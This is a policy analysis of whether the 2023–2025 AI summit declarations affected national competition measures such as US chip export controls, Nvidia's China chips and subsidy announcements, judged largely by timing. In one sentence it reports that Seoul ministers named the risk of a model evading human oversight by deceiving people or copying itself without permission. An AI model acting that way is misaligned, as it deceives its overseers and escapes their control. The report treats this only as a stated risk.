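# AI summit declarations and national AI competition policies: what the timing shows, 2023 to 2025

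## What the summits declared and how to judge their effect on national policy

At the international AI summits, governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK ran the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and France, with India as co-chair, ran the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). The series has no formal structure, and hosts volunteer case by case (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2025). At each summit governments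 endorse a common text, called a declaration (in Paris, a statement). These texts are political promises without legal force. When the EU prepared to sign, it classed all three Seoul texts as non-binding instruments (Council of the European Union, *Information to the Council and request for endorsement*, 2024), and it did the same for the Paris statement (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, itself includes the words "voluntary and non-binding".

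Over the same months, several of these governments were competing hard, tightening controls on chip exports, paying chipmakers to build factories at home and publishing plans to lead the world in AI. The declarations may have restrained some of this competition, or they may have coincided with it without affecting it. National policy may also have influenced the declarations. Or the two may have followed separate schedules that sometimes overlapped.

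### Competitive measures and why chips matter so much

A competitive measure is a government act meant to gain or protect a national lead in AI. The most direct kind is the export control, which requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. BIS can apply a control to a product, such as every chip above a certain speed, or to a customer. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and BIS usually refuses that licence.

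Chip subsidies are grants, loans or tax credits for firms that build chip factories in the country. In a compute programme, a government pays for data centres, or for time on them, so that its researchers and companies have the computing power ("compute") to train and run AI systems. A national plan to lead in AI usually combines several of these measures. Such plans are hard to date because they may include a measure that takes effect a year later, or one that already exists.

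Chips come up throughout this subject for two reasons. The first is that training a large AI model requires an enormous number of calculations, and more calculation has generally produced more capable models. Training takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A week after Bletchley, British ministers told Parliament that greater computing power was partly responsible for the speed of AI progress (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The second reason is that governments can control chips more easily than any other ingredient of AI. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, and customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but not an idea in a published paper.

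This reasoning has a weakness. In the British statement, ministers named innovations in model design as the other driver, and if engineers with poorer chips can make up the difference through better design, a lead in chips gives less of an advantage than governments hope. This matters less for a study of timing, because governments act on what they believe about chips, whether or not the belief is right.

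### What governments promised, verb by verb

Diplomats rank verbs by strength. They use "resolve" to announce an intention, "affirm" or "recognise" only to state a shared view, and "note" only to acknowledge that something exists. Listing the strong verbs and what follows them is therefore a quick way to find out what a declaration's signatories are expected to do.

The UK Government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the word "resolve" four times. The signatories resolve to work together on safe AI through existing forums, to intensify their cooperation on the risks of "frontier" AI (the most capable models), to support a network of scientific research on frontier safety, and to keep up a global dialogue while continuing that research. All four commitments are to meet or study. The closest the signatories come to a duty to act is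 a promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and they leave what is appropriate largely to each country, since they accept that approaches may differ with "national circumstances". They also mention in passing that investment in technology is accelerating, and conclude that understanding the risks is urgent, but they do not call for anyone to invest less.

The Seoul summit produced three texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024): a declaration by leaders, an annexed statement of intent on safety science, and a longer statement by ministers the next day. The leaders' declaration relies mostly on the verbs "affirm", "recognise", "support" and "aim". The ministers use firmer language when they write about spreading or promoting AI. They describe themselves as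 "committed" four times, to an environment that favours innovation, more AI resources for researchers, AI education, and advances in the technology itself. The only reference to chips is in a passage on energy use, where the ministers encourage companies to try low-power ones.

The Seoul ministers, if anything, lean towards subsidies. They recognise that governments have a role in prioritising financial investment and research for AI innovation, and add that governments should also consider legal frameworks. A minister could have endorsed that paragraph and still signed a grant to a chipmaker without contradicting it.

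Seoul is also where governments came closest to a limit on capability. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. They did not set any thresholds or agree on what a government should do when a model crosses one, and the Paris Statement contains no thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats defining the thresholds and agreeing on responses as the next job for states in the summit series.

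Companies went further than states did. At Seoul, AI developers pledged "not to develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies themselves would set. This was the only conditional limit on capability to come out of these three summits, and governments merely noted it in the leaders' declaration. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twenty companies signed the pledge and that eight of them had failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

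Of the summit declarations, the Paris one uses the weakest verbs. In the final text, which Digital Watch published as *AI Action Summit* (2025), the signatories recognise the need for dialogue, commend the two earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. A commentary on eTrade for all, a trade and development site, describes that "noted" as just short of ignoring the safety commitments. The strongest commitments on risk are to keep addressing threats to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The text mentions "hardware" once, in connection with energy, and "compute" once, as something a new platform for public-interest AI will support. One of the listed priorities, "driving industrial recovery and development", is so broad that any subsidy programme could claim it as its purpose.

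None of the texts from these three summits mentions chip exports, subsidies to chipmakers or a limit on what an AI system may be able to do. Any conflict between a government's signature and its industrial policy would therefore have had to come from the general principles. The Seoul leaders called for bridging digital divides between countries, and the Paris signatories put AI accessibility first on their list of priorities. A country whose companies could not buy advanced chips might have cited those lines to argue that the government refusing the export licence was being inconsistent, though not that it had breached a commitment.

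A summit might also restrain a measure that its declaration does not mention. A host that wants a rival power to attend has a motive to hold back an unfriendly rule until the delegates have gone home. The lack of any mention of chips therefore makes restraint less likely but does not rule it out.

### The civil-use note

Another limit on the Paris Statement is a note at its head that confines it to civil applications and use of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The version that EU governments received three days before the summit, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same words in a footnote, so the drafters had settled the point before the delegates met.

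The reference to previous summits is fair as a description of practice, but the Bletchley Declaration has no such clause, and the agenda set the limit there. The UK Government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two risks as the focus: misuse, such as an attacker using AI for a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It referred to combating misuse by non-state actors. Trade, chips and the use of AI by armed forces were not on the list. The limit began to appear in the text at Seoul, where several passages cover only AI that is "commercially" or "publicly" available, and Paris made it a rule.

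Military AI has its own forums. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) follows the debate through the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). In its survey of 2024, SIPRI treated military and civilian AI governance as distinct efforts.

The Paris statement's focus on civil uses matters for chips because the United States defends its limits on chip exports as a matter of national security. The chips that train a chatbot can also serve a foreign military, so it wants a say in who gets them. Most of the buyers who lose out may be civilian firms, but the stated purpose is military, so a statement on civil uses gives nobody a basis for objecting. Any government can keep a measure outside the Paris text by classifying it as national security. The UK, which declined to sign, complained of roughly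 this gap. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that the British government felt the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

The note only partly exempts subsidies and national plans, because governments defend them both on security grounds and as a source of jobs and growth, which are civil purposes. These measures still don't conflict with the declarations, because the signatories wrote nothing about them.

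### What each verdict needs

Four verdicts are possible for any competitive measure that falls near a summit, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Verdict | The claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | A government dropped, delayed or weakened a planned measure because of a summit or its declaration | Proof of the earlier plan, proof of the change, and a document or official naming the summit as a reason |
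| Accompanied | A government announced the measure at a summit or alongside it, and neither changed the other | A shared platform or date |
| Followed | A declaration's content or signatories changed because national policy had already changed | A dated change in national policy, then a change in the text or the list of signatories |
| Unrelated | Something other than the summit fixed the date | A legal, budgetary or political deadline on record |

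"Restrained" is the hardest label to justify. It requires proof of the earlier plan, to compare with the final measure, and a stated reason for the change, since a postponed chip rule could just as well reflect lobbying by chipmakers or a slow legal review. Dates also help show whether a declaration could have restrained a measure. EU governments discussed the draft Seoul texts on 8 May 2024, thirteen days before the summit opened. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission had combined the two steps of the EU's approval procedure because the organisers told it late that there would be documents to sign. If a government had already settled a measure by 8 May, the summit's date could have affected it, but the declaration's wording is unlikely to have done so.

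This strict test can miss real cases of restraint, because governments strike bargains in private and an official who held back a rule to please a guest may never put that on paper. When the record contains no evidence of restraint, the proper finding is that none has come to light, which is a weaker claim than that there was no restraint. The size of the effect also matters. A three-week delay meets the definition but counts for much less than a cancelled rule.

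"Accompanied" is a weaker finding that requires less evidence. It mostly shows that a government was not embarrassed to do both things at once. Such cases can be expected because each host shapes its own summit and, as Velasco and colleagues point out, can fit it to its national interests and the needs of its industry. They also credit the summits with moving governments to act, though their examples are safety institutes and company pledges, which are not competitive measures. The American executive order on AI, issued just before Bletchley, shows why the test needs care. The order dealt largely with safety, so the first question is which parts of it, if any, were competitive measures. If some were, the next question is whether American officials used the summit to present them.

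A judgement of "followed" depends on the order of events, and drafts are the best evidence. Paragraph 4 of the Paris draft of 7 February 2025 includes a sentence about work towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance. In the published Statement, that sentence is replaced by one in which the signatories take note of discussions in other international forums. Comparing the two versions shows that the wording changed in the last few days, but not who asked for the change or whether a shift in national policy led to it.

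Lists of signatories need the same caution. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that China signed at Bletchley, did not sign at Seoul and signed again in Paris. Hosts decide which countries to invite to each session, so a country can be missing from a list because fewer were invited, rather than because its policy changed. Countries can also join after a summit. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the event.

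Classifying a policy as "unrelated" to a summit should also require evidence that something else set its date. A statute may require a rule by a certain day, a budget year may be ending, or a president may want the paperwork finished before leaving office. If a document shows such a deadline, the deadline explains the date, and the overlap with the summit is a coincidence unless officials also made use of the occasion.

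The closeness of a policy measure to a summit in time does not show whether the summit influenced it. The periods from thirty days before to thirty days after each of the three summits of 2023 to 2025 cover 186 of the 1,096 days in those years, so about one measure in six would have fallen within a month of a summit even if governments had chosen their dates at random. Governments do not choose dates at random, which makes timing even weaker evidence, because the same burst of public attention to AI can produce both a summit and a chip rule without either causing the other.

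If a government tightens its chip controls two weeks after a summit, the date alone does not show how the two events are related. The government may have held the rule back to avoid spoiling the meeting, or timed it to reinforce a speech given there. The declaration may have been vague because everyone knew the rule was coming. The timing may also be a coincidence, with the lawyers finishing their work that week. Only the documents behind these decisions can show which explanation is correct.

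## October and November 2023: US chip controls and the Bletchley Declaration

The chip controls in force when governments met at Bletchley date from 7 October 2022, when BIS announced a rule meant to keep China from buying or making high-end chips (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needed a licence only if it passed both a threshold for speed and one for interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) puts these thresholds at 4,800 on BIS's performance measure and 600 gigabytes per second.

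The rationale for the bandwidth test was that the chips that train a large model constantly pass results to one another. But chip designers could easily get around it by slowing down a chip's links and leaving its speed alone. Within months Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, was offering China the A800 in place of the blocked A100, and the H800 in place of the H100. According to Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*, the H800 had as much computing power as the H100 at some of the settings AI developers use.

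BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023, 15 days before the Bletchley summit opened.

### What BIS changed

BIS dropped the interconnect test, so speed alone was now enough to restrict a chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around that test. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the speed limit with a larger number of smaller chips. For example, a chip with a performance of 4,000 is below the 4,800 line, but two of them together provide 8,000. If each has 400 square millimetres of silicon, its density is 10, which is above the new limit of 5.92, so the exporter needs a licence.

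The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), set these terms for data-centre chips going to China:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
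| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to object |

Chips for consumer products were exempt from these terms unless their performance reached 4,800, in which case the exporter had to notify BIS. In a securities filing, Nvidia (2023) listed the RTX 4090, a gaming card, among the affected products.

BIS also changed the rules on buyers, citing reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad. A seller anywhere in the world now needed a licence if the customer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For example, a seller would need a licence to supply these chips to a data centre in Singapore that belonged to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. The rule did not stop Chinese companies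 from renting computing power from someone else's data centre, though BIS asked for comments on how it might regulate that.

BIS also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, on the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the package, identifies the designers as Biren and Moore Threads. Any factory making chips for the listed organisations, in Taiwan or elsewhere, now needed an American licence to deliver them. The listings took effect the same day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

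Besides China, the new rules affected other countries that would sign the Bletchley Declaration. Nvidia's filing lists Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries newly subject to the licence requirement, although BIS said it would generally approve exports there. A companion rule on chipmaking equipment extended to the Netherlands, home of ASML, the dominant maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch government had already restricted ASML's newer models, but Rhodium Group calculated that the American rule also covered a machine two generations older than the oldest one the Dutch had restricted.

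### Why the rule caught the H800 and missed the H20

BIS defines total processing performance as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on a chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is the basic step of matrix multiplication. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core of AI computing reduces to matrix multiplication. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so one can usually calculate total processing performance by multiplying the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet by the bit length.

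The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

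BIS counts only a chip's "dense" speed, not the higher "sparse" speed that Nvidia can advertise. In sparse mode, Nvidia's chips can skip some of the work when at least two of every four values are zero.

For the H800, the H100's speeds will serve, given Reuters' report that the two chips matched at some AI settings. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) lists dense speeds of 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits:

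- 989 × 16 = 15,824
- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The higher figure is more than three times the 4,800 limit. The H800 would also have failed the density test unless it had at least 2,670 square millimetres of silicon. For comparison, the A100, a large chip, has 826.

This calculation corrects the account that officials gave at the time. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes* reported them as saying that the new density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, but that threshold was for chips that nobody had designed yet. The H800 had been over the speed limit since 2022 and was legal only because its links were slow, so it became restricted when BIS stopped considering link speed. The same was true of the A800, which Nvidia listed among its products with a performance of 4,800 or more.

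Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives its dense speed at 16 bits as about 148 trillion operations per second, and 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is 1.3 per cent below 2,400, where the density limit for notification drops from 3.2 to 1.6. The 3.2 limit starts at 1,600, so to avoid notification the H20 still needed more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. With silicon the size of the A100's, its density would be about 2.9. BIS counts the whole area of the logic silicon, so a designer can lower the density by keeping a big chip and leaving parts of it idle. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

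The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, but its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes per second, 50 per cent above the 2022 threshold, which no longer applied. It also has fast memory, which the formula does not include. Memory speed is usually the bottleneck when a company runs a finished model rather than trains one, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). BIS had written its limits with training in mind, and Nvidia built a chip that was weak at training but good at running finished models.

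### Why the rule came in mid-October

At the start of October, Freifeld and Alper (2023), in *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month*, reported for Reuters on how American officials were choosing the date for the new controls. One official said the administration had settled on or near the first anniversary of the 2022 rule, partly to "establish a clear cadence". President Biden also hoped that Xi Jinping would come to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco in November, and officials feared that new controls just beforehand would keep him away. Sources said any rule not ready by early October would probably have to wait until after APEC.

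The rule was not ready by early October. The official told Reuters that technical work remained, and BIS had to answer 43 public comments on 78 topics. BIS published the rule ten days after the anniversary, about a month before Xi was due. So the fear of upsetting him influenced the administration's planning, but not enough to make it wait when the work ran late.

Nothing similar has come to light about Bletchley, which neither the two Reuters reports nor the BIS press release mentions. This silence is more informative than usual because officials told reporters that they were planning around another summit that they wanted China to attend. In the same conversations, they apparently said nothing about Bletchley, which was two weeks closer and which China was also to attend. Reporters may not have asked, or officials may have thought China would go to Bletchley regardless.

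Bletchley would also have mattered less to US officials for a simpler reason, which is that Biden was hosting APEC and wanted to meet Xi himself. The British government was hosting Bletchley, and it had good reason to want no disruption in October but no power over American export licences. Planning around APEC may even have moved the rule closer to Bletchley. Once officials had ruled out the weeks before APEC, they could either publish in October, shortly before the British summit, or delay by at least a month.

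The October rule is therefore best classed as "unrelated" to Bletchley, because two other dates explain its timing. The evidence is limited because it comes from unnamed officials, and because an anniversary that officials choose as a target is less binding than a date in a statute.

On a call with reporters on 16 October, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the administration would update the rules "at least annually", which was another reason to expect controls in the autumn. If a government revises its controls every year, a revision will eventually fall near a summit, whatever the summit is about.

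### The rule's effective date, and the date for Nvidia

BIS gave two dates for the chip rule to take effect. The press release gives 16 November, thirty days after the announcement, but the rule itself gives 17 November, which is the date with legal force. The dates seem to differ because the rule's thirty days ran from the day it went on public display, which was 18 October according to a BIS notice reproduced by Visual Compliance.

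The US government brought forward the controls on the chips that mattered most by more than three weeks. On 23 October it told Nvidia that the controls on its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S were "effective immediately", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported from a company filing. The restriction on the H800 was therefore in force nine days before the summit.

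Nvidia did not say why the government had changed the timing, and the Commerce Department declined to comment, according to Reuters (2023). The government most likely wanted to prevent stockpiling. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders to China before the rule took effect. BIS had warned about this problem in the rule itself, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on parts. Whatever the reason, Washington sped up its controls in the week before the summit, which is evidence against the idea that it was softening them for Bletchley's sake.

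### China's own initiative

On 18 October, the day after BIS published its chip controls, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the opening of the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and much of it would have fitted in the Bletchley Declaration. It calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI under human control and acting jointly against misuse by terrorists. But it also opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures".

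The Initiative is plainly aimed at the American chip controls, but it was probably not a reply to this particular rule, despite the close dates. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, traces the complaint back to a Chinese position paper of November 2022, a month after the first controls, and to a speech at the UN Security Council in July 2023, in which China's ambassador attacked "exclusive small clubs". Chinese officials had also known for weeks that new American rules were coming. Huang sees the timing as aimed at Bletchley, and calls it "striking" that Xi spoke on the eve of the British summit. China plausibly wanted to set out its position before the summit, but the Belt and Road Forum gave Xi an audience of developing countries on a date that China had set, and he could have made the same speech there if the British had never planned a summit.

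In the Initiative, China objected to exclusive groups and coercive measures. The Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed two weeks later, mentions neither. Its nearest equivalent is a passage on bridging the digital divide, which concerns help for developing countries. It isn't known whether Chinese diplomats tried to get their objection into the Declaration.

China was also using export controls. Rhodium Group lists restrictions on gallium, germanium and graphite, which chip and battery makers need, among the ways Beijing was showing that it could retaliate. Rhodium judged that this retaliation did little to moderate American policy.

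### Bletchley

Two days before the summit, on 30 October, Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. It is the American measure closest in time to Bletchley, though it is only partly competitive. Rhodium Group described it as an attempt to balance stimulating innovation against drawing boundaries, and the boundaries were the part better suited to a safety summit. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, mention bilateral agreements between Britain and the United States on safety standards among the summit's results, but no American announcement there about chips or investment. The order may well have accompanied the summit as a safety measure, but there is little sign that American officials used Bletchley to promote any parts of it meant to strengthen the country's lead.

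The British government announced money for computing power at the summit, the one clear case of a competitive measure that accompanied the Declaration. Britain had just asked other governments to agree that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, and it saw no contradiction in paying for more of the equipment that runs such systems. Safety researchers also need computing power, so the two aims were partly compatible.

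On 1 November, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Declaration. The UK government (2023) called it a "world-first agreement" and noted that both the United States and China were present. The American controls and the Declaration concerned much the same technology. On the call of 16 October, Raimondo had said that the controls would "significantly slow" China's development of "next generation frontier" AI. The Declaration focuses on "frontier" models, and both texts identify foundation models as the relevant kind. Both also cite cyberattacks as a risk. However, BIS was worried about what the Chinese military could do with these models, while the Bletchley signatories were worried about misuse by anyone and about systems escaping human control. These concerns are compatible, so an American official could hold both and sign the Declaration in good faith.

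On the second day, a smaller group joined a plan to test new models, before and after release, for risks including threats to national security. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records the plan, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China. The participating governments wrote of collaborating with others that had "aligned interests". According to Hall and Ray, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, did attend that day's closed-door government meetings, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. China was thus welcome to discuss the risks and to sign a general text about them, but it had no part in the testing plan, the more practical of the two outcomes.

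### Was China's signature an achievement?

Defenders of Bletchley can fairly object that this is too much to expect of a first meeting. Two weeks after the United States tightened chip controls meant to hold back Chinese AI, the US and Chinese governments signed the same declaration. Hall and Ray noted that headlines had focused on this "remarkable feat", at a time when the signatories seemed to agree on little else. *From Turing to Tomorrow* likewise credits Britain with the first major international declaration on AI safety to carry both signatures, while conceding that Britain's international leverage is limited. Raimondo appeared on the same stage as Wu and told the audience that "even as nations compete vigorously", they had to look for global solutions to global problems.

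Getting China to sign was a real achievement, since China had a fresh grievance and an initiative of its own to promote, and could have stayed away without serious consequences. But the summit's share of the credit depends on how likely China was to refuse, and there are reasons to think it was not very likely to. Relations were already improving. Raimondo had visited China in August, and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had met China's foreign minister in September. Washington had warned Beijing about the new controls to avoid a shock. Signing also didn't require either government to change its policy, because the Declaration contains no commitment on chips. Hall and Ray themselves suspected that it was easier to unite 27 countries around vague long-term risks than around more divisive problems.

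The objection is therefore compatible with the case against Bletchley's influence on competition. A summit can bring two rivals together without changing their rivalry, and quite possibly Bletchley could bring the US and China together only because it left their rivalry alone. If the British had put export controls on the agenda, the Americans would have had a reason to refuse a text that questioned the controls, and the Chinese would have had a reason to refuse one that accepted them. This is speculation, but Raimondo's remark on stage suggests that she took competition as a given and saw cooperation as something to fit around it.

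### After the summit

Xi attended the APEC summit in San Francisco and met Biden in mid-November, within days of the rule's formal effective date. The new controls had not kept him away, just as they had not kept his vice-minister away from Bletchley. Washington really cared about the Xi-Biden meeting, and it influenced when officials hoped to publish the rule. But there is no evidence that it weakened the text, which Rhodium Group judged more ambitious than the 2022 original.

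In December, Raimondo warned American chip designers that if they redesigned chips to fall below her department's thresholds, she would restrict the new chips too. Rhodium had already interpreted the October rules as a message to the industry not to bother making fast chips for China. Nvidia still made the H20, the kind of chip Raimondo had warned about, and sold it in China until 2025, when the two governments began bargaining over those sales.

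## May 2024: the Seoul Declaration and a week of chip subsidies

At their November 2023 meeting near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed that experts from the two governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. By 24 May, France, South Korea and China had each committed public money to AI or chips, and a committee of the US House of Representatives had voted for a bill to allow export controls on AI models. All four countries took part in the summit.

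### Geneva and the new tariffs

The Geneva talks produced no agreement. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which Geopolitechs translated, China wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance and took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". The White House described open lines of communication on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition", so it evidently didn't expect the talks to replace the competition.

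On the day of the talks, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese goods, including electric cars, medical gloves and port cranes. The rate on semiconductors was to rise from 25 to 50 per cent in 2025, according to Skadden's *US Announces New Tariffs on Chinese-Origin Goods, With an Exclusion Process* (2024). American officials had worried about upsetting Xi's visit to San Francisco but do not seem to have had the same worry about the Geneva talks, perhaps because the envoys were much less senior.

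The tariffs are best treated as unrelated to Seoul. They resulted from a long review of trade with China, which ended that day with a 193-page report, according to PwC's *Biden Administration announces tariff hikes on Chinese imports* (2024). They also had little to do with AI, because tariffs protect American chipmakers from Chinese imports at home, and China was trying to buy the chips that matter most for training large models.

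### Two texts and two lists of countries

On 21 May, leaders met by video link, and ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Ministers met in Seoul the next day, and the same signatories and 17 more countries signed the Ministerial Statement. The 17 included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. They also included the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which the American chip rules of October 2023 had affected.

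The leaders wrote mostly about values and institutions. They called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values" and said in an annex that they aimed to build an international network for AI safety science. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the growth of government AI safety institutes among the summit's real results, since Japan, South Korea and Canada had now announced their own.

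The ministers left out democratic values, possibly because some governments on their longer list of signatories would have objected, and described the dangers in more detail. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

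During the leaders' session, Emmanuel Macron, whose country would host the next summit, was promoting French AI in Paris. He called AI an "existential battle" for France and Europe, and announced a new investment fund, a quarter of it from the state, and €400 million for AI at nine universities, according to Euronews' *Macron announces new investments in tech* (2024). He was speaking ahead of VivaTech, a technology fair that opened in Paris that week. The university programme dated from June 2023, according to Research Professional News' *French AI clusters up and running with €360m to play with* (2024), which gives a slightly lower budget. The fair explains the date of the announcement better than the Seoul summit does, so this measure also counts as unrelated to the summit.

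### Why China signed neither text

China could not have signed the leaders' Declaration, because the hosts had not invited it to that session. The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported this the day before the summit, and CSIS also says that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China's absence from the Declaration's signatories is therefore not evidence of a change in its policy.

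China's absence from the signatories of the Ministerial Statement is harder to explain. A Chinese delegation attended in person and joined the discussions on AI safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neither the hosts nor China appears to have given a reason.

China's account of the Geneva talks, from a week earlier, suggests two reasons why it refused to sign at Seoul. It resented the American restrictions, and it wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. But it had signed at Bletchley despite both complaints and would sign again in Paris, so they don't explain why it refused at Seoul in particular.

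The text itself may have been the obstacle for China. The ministers said they were building on the priorities from the summit's first day, which China had not been invited to discuss. They also planned to share test data and write safety testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes. That is much closer to the Bletchley testing plan, which China had no part in, than to the general declaration China signed there. This explanation fits the record best, but it is still a guess.

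Although China's signature was missing, at least one Chinese company was among the 16 developers that signed the separate safety pledge at Seoul. The list of signatories later grew to twenty and included Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. None of the three had published its promised safety framework by the time *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* appeared. Beijing apparently did not mind its companies making safety promises at the summit, so it is less likely to have objected to the subject itself. Labeling China's missing signature "followed" would require a dated change in Chinese policy between Bletchley and Seoul, and no such change is known.

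### The ENFORCE Act

Also on 22 May, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 3 for the ENFORCE Act, a bill to let BIS control exports of AI models as well as chips. A company can send a model abroad as a file, without shipping hardware. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, argued that BIS could stop advanced chips from reaching China but lacked "the clear legal authority" to do the same for AI systems, according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The bill would also have let the government stop Americans from working with foreigners on AI systems that threatened national security.

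It is not entirely clear which models the sponsors meant to control. McCaul told the committee that the bill would allow controls on closed systems without affecting open-source ones, which anyone can download. But when lawmakers unveiled the bill on 8 May, Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* reported that it would remove legal obstacles to controlling open-source models in particular, and gave the example of 01.AI, which had built a model on Meta's freely available Llama system. The committee amended the bill before voting, which may explain the difference.

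The bill was partly a response to fears, reported by Reuters, that America's adversaries could use AI models to launch cyberattacks or create biological weapons. The ministers in Seoul had just named biological weapons as a severe risk, so a safety declaration could have strengthened the case for the bill, even though one might expect it to restrain competition. But McCaul did not mention the summit in his speech to the committee. He spoke mainly about China's military and its surveillance of its own people, and compared AI to the Manhattan Project.

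The vote also does not show that the American government contradicted at home what it had signed in Seoul, because the administration signed the Ministerial Statement, while a committee of Congress under a Republican chairman passed the bill. The White House did not respond when reporters asked whether it supported the bill, according to the Cyprus Mail. The administration did have preliminary plans of its own to restrict the most advanced models but had not yet turned them into a rule.

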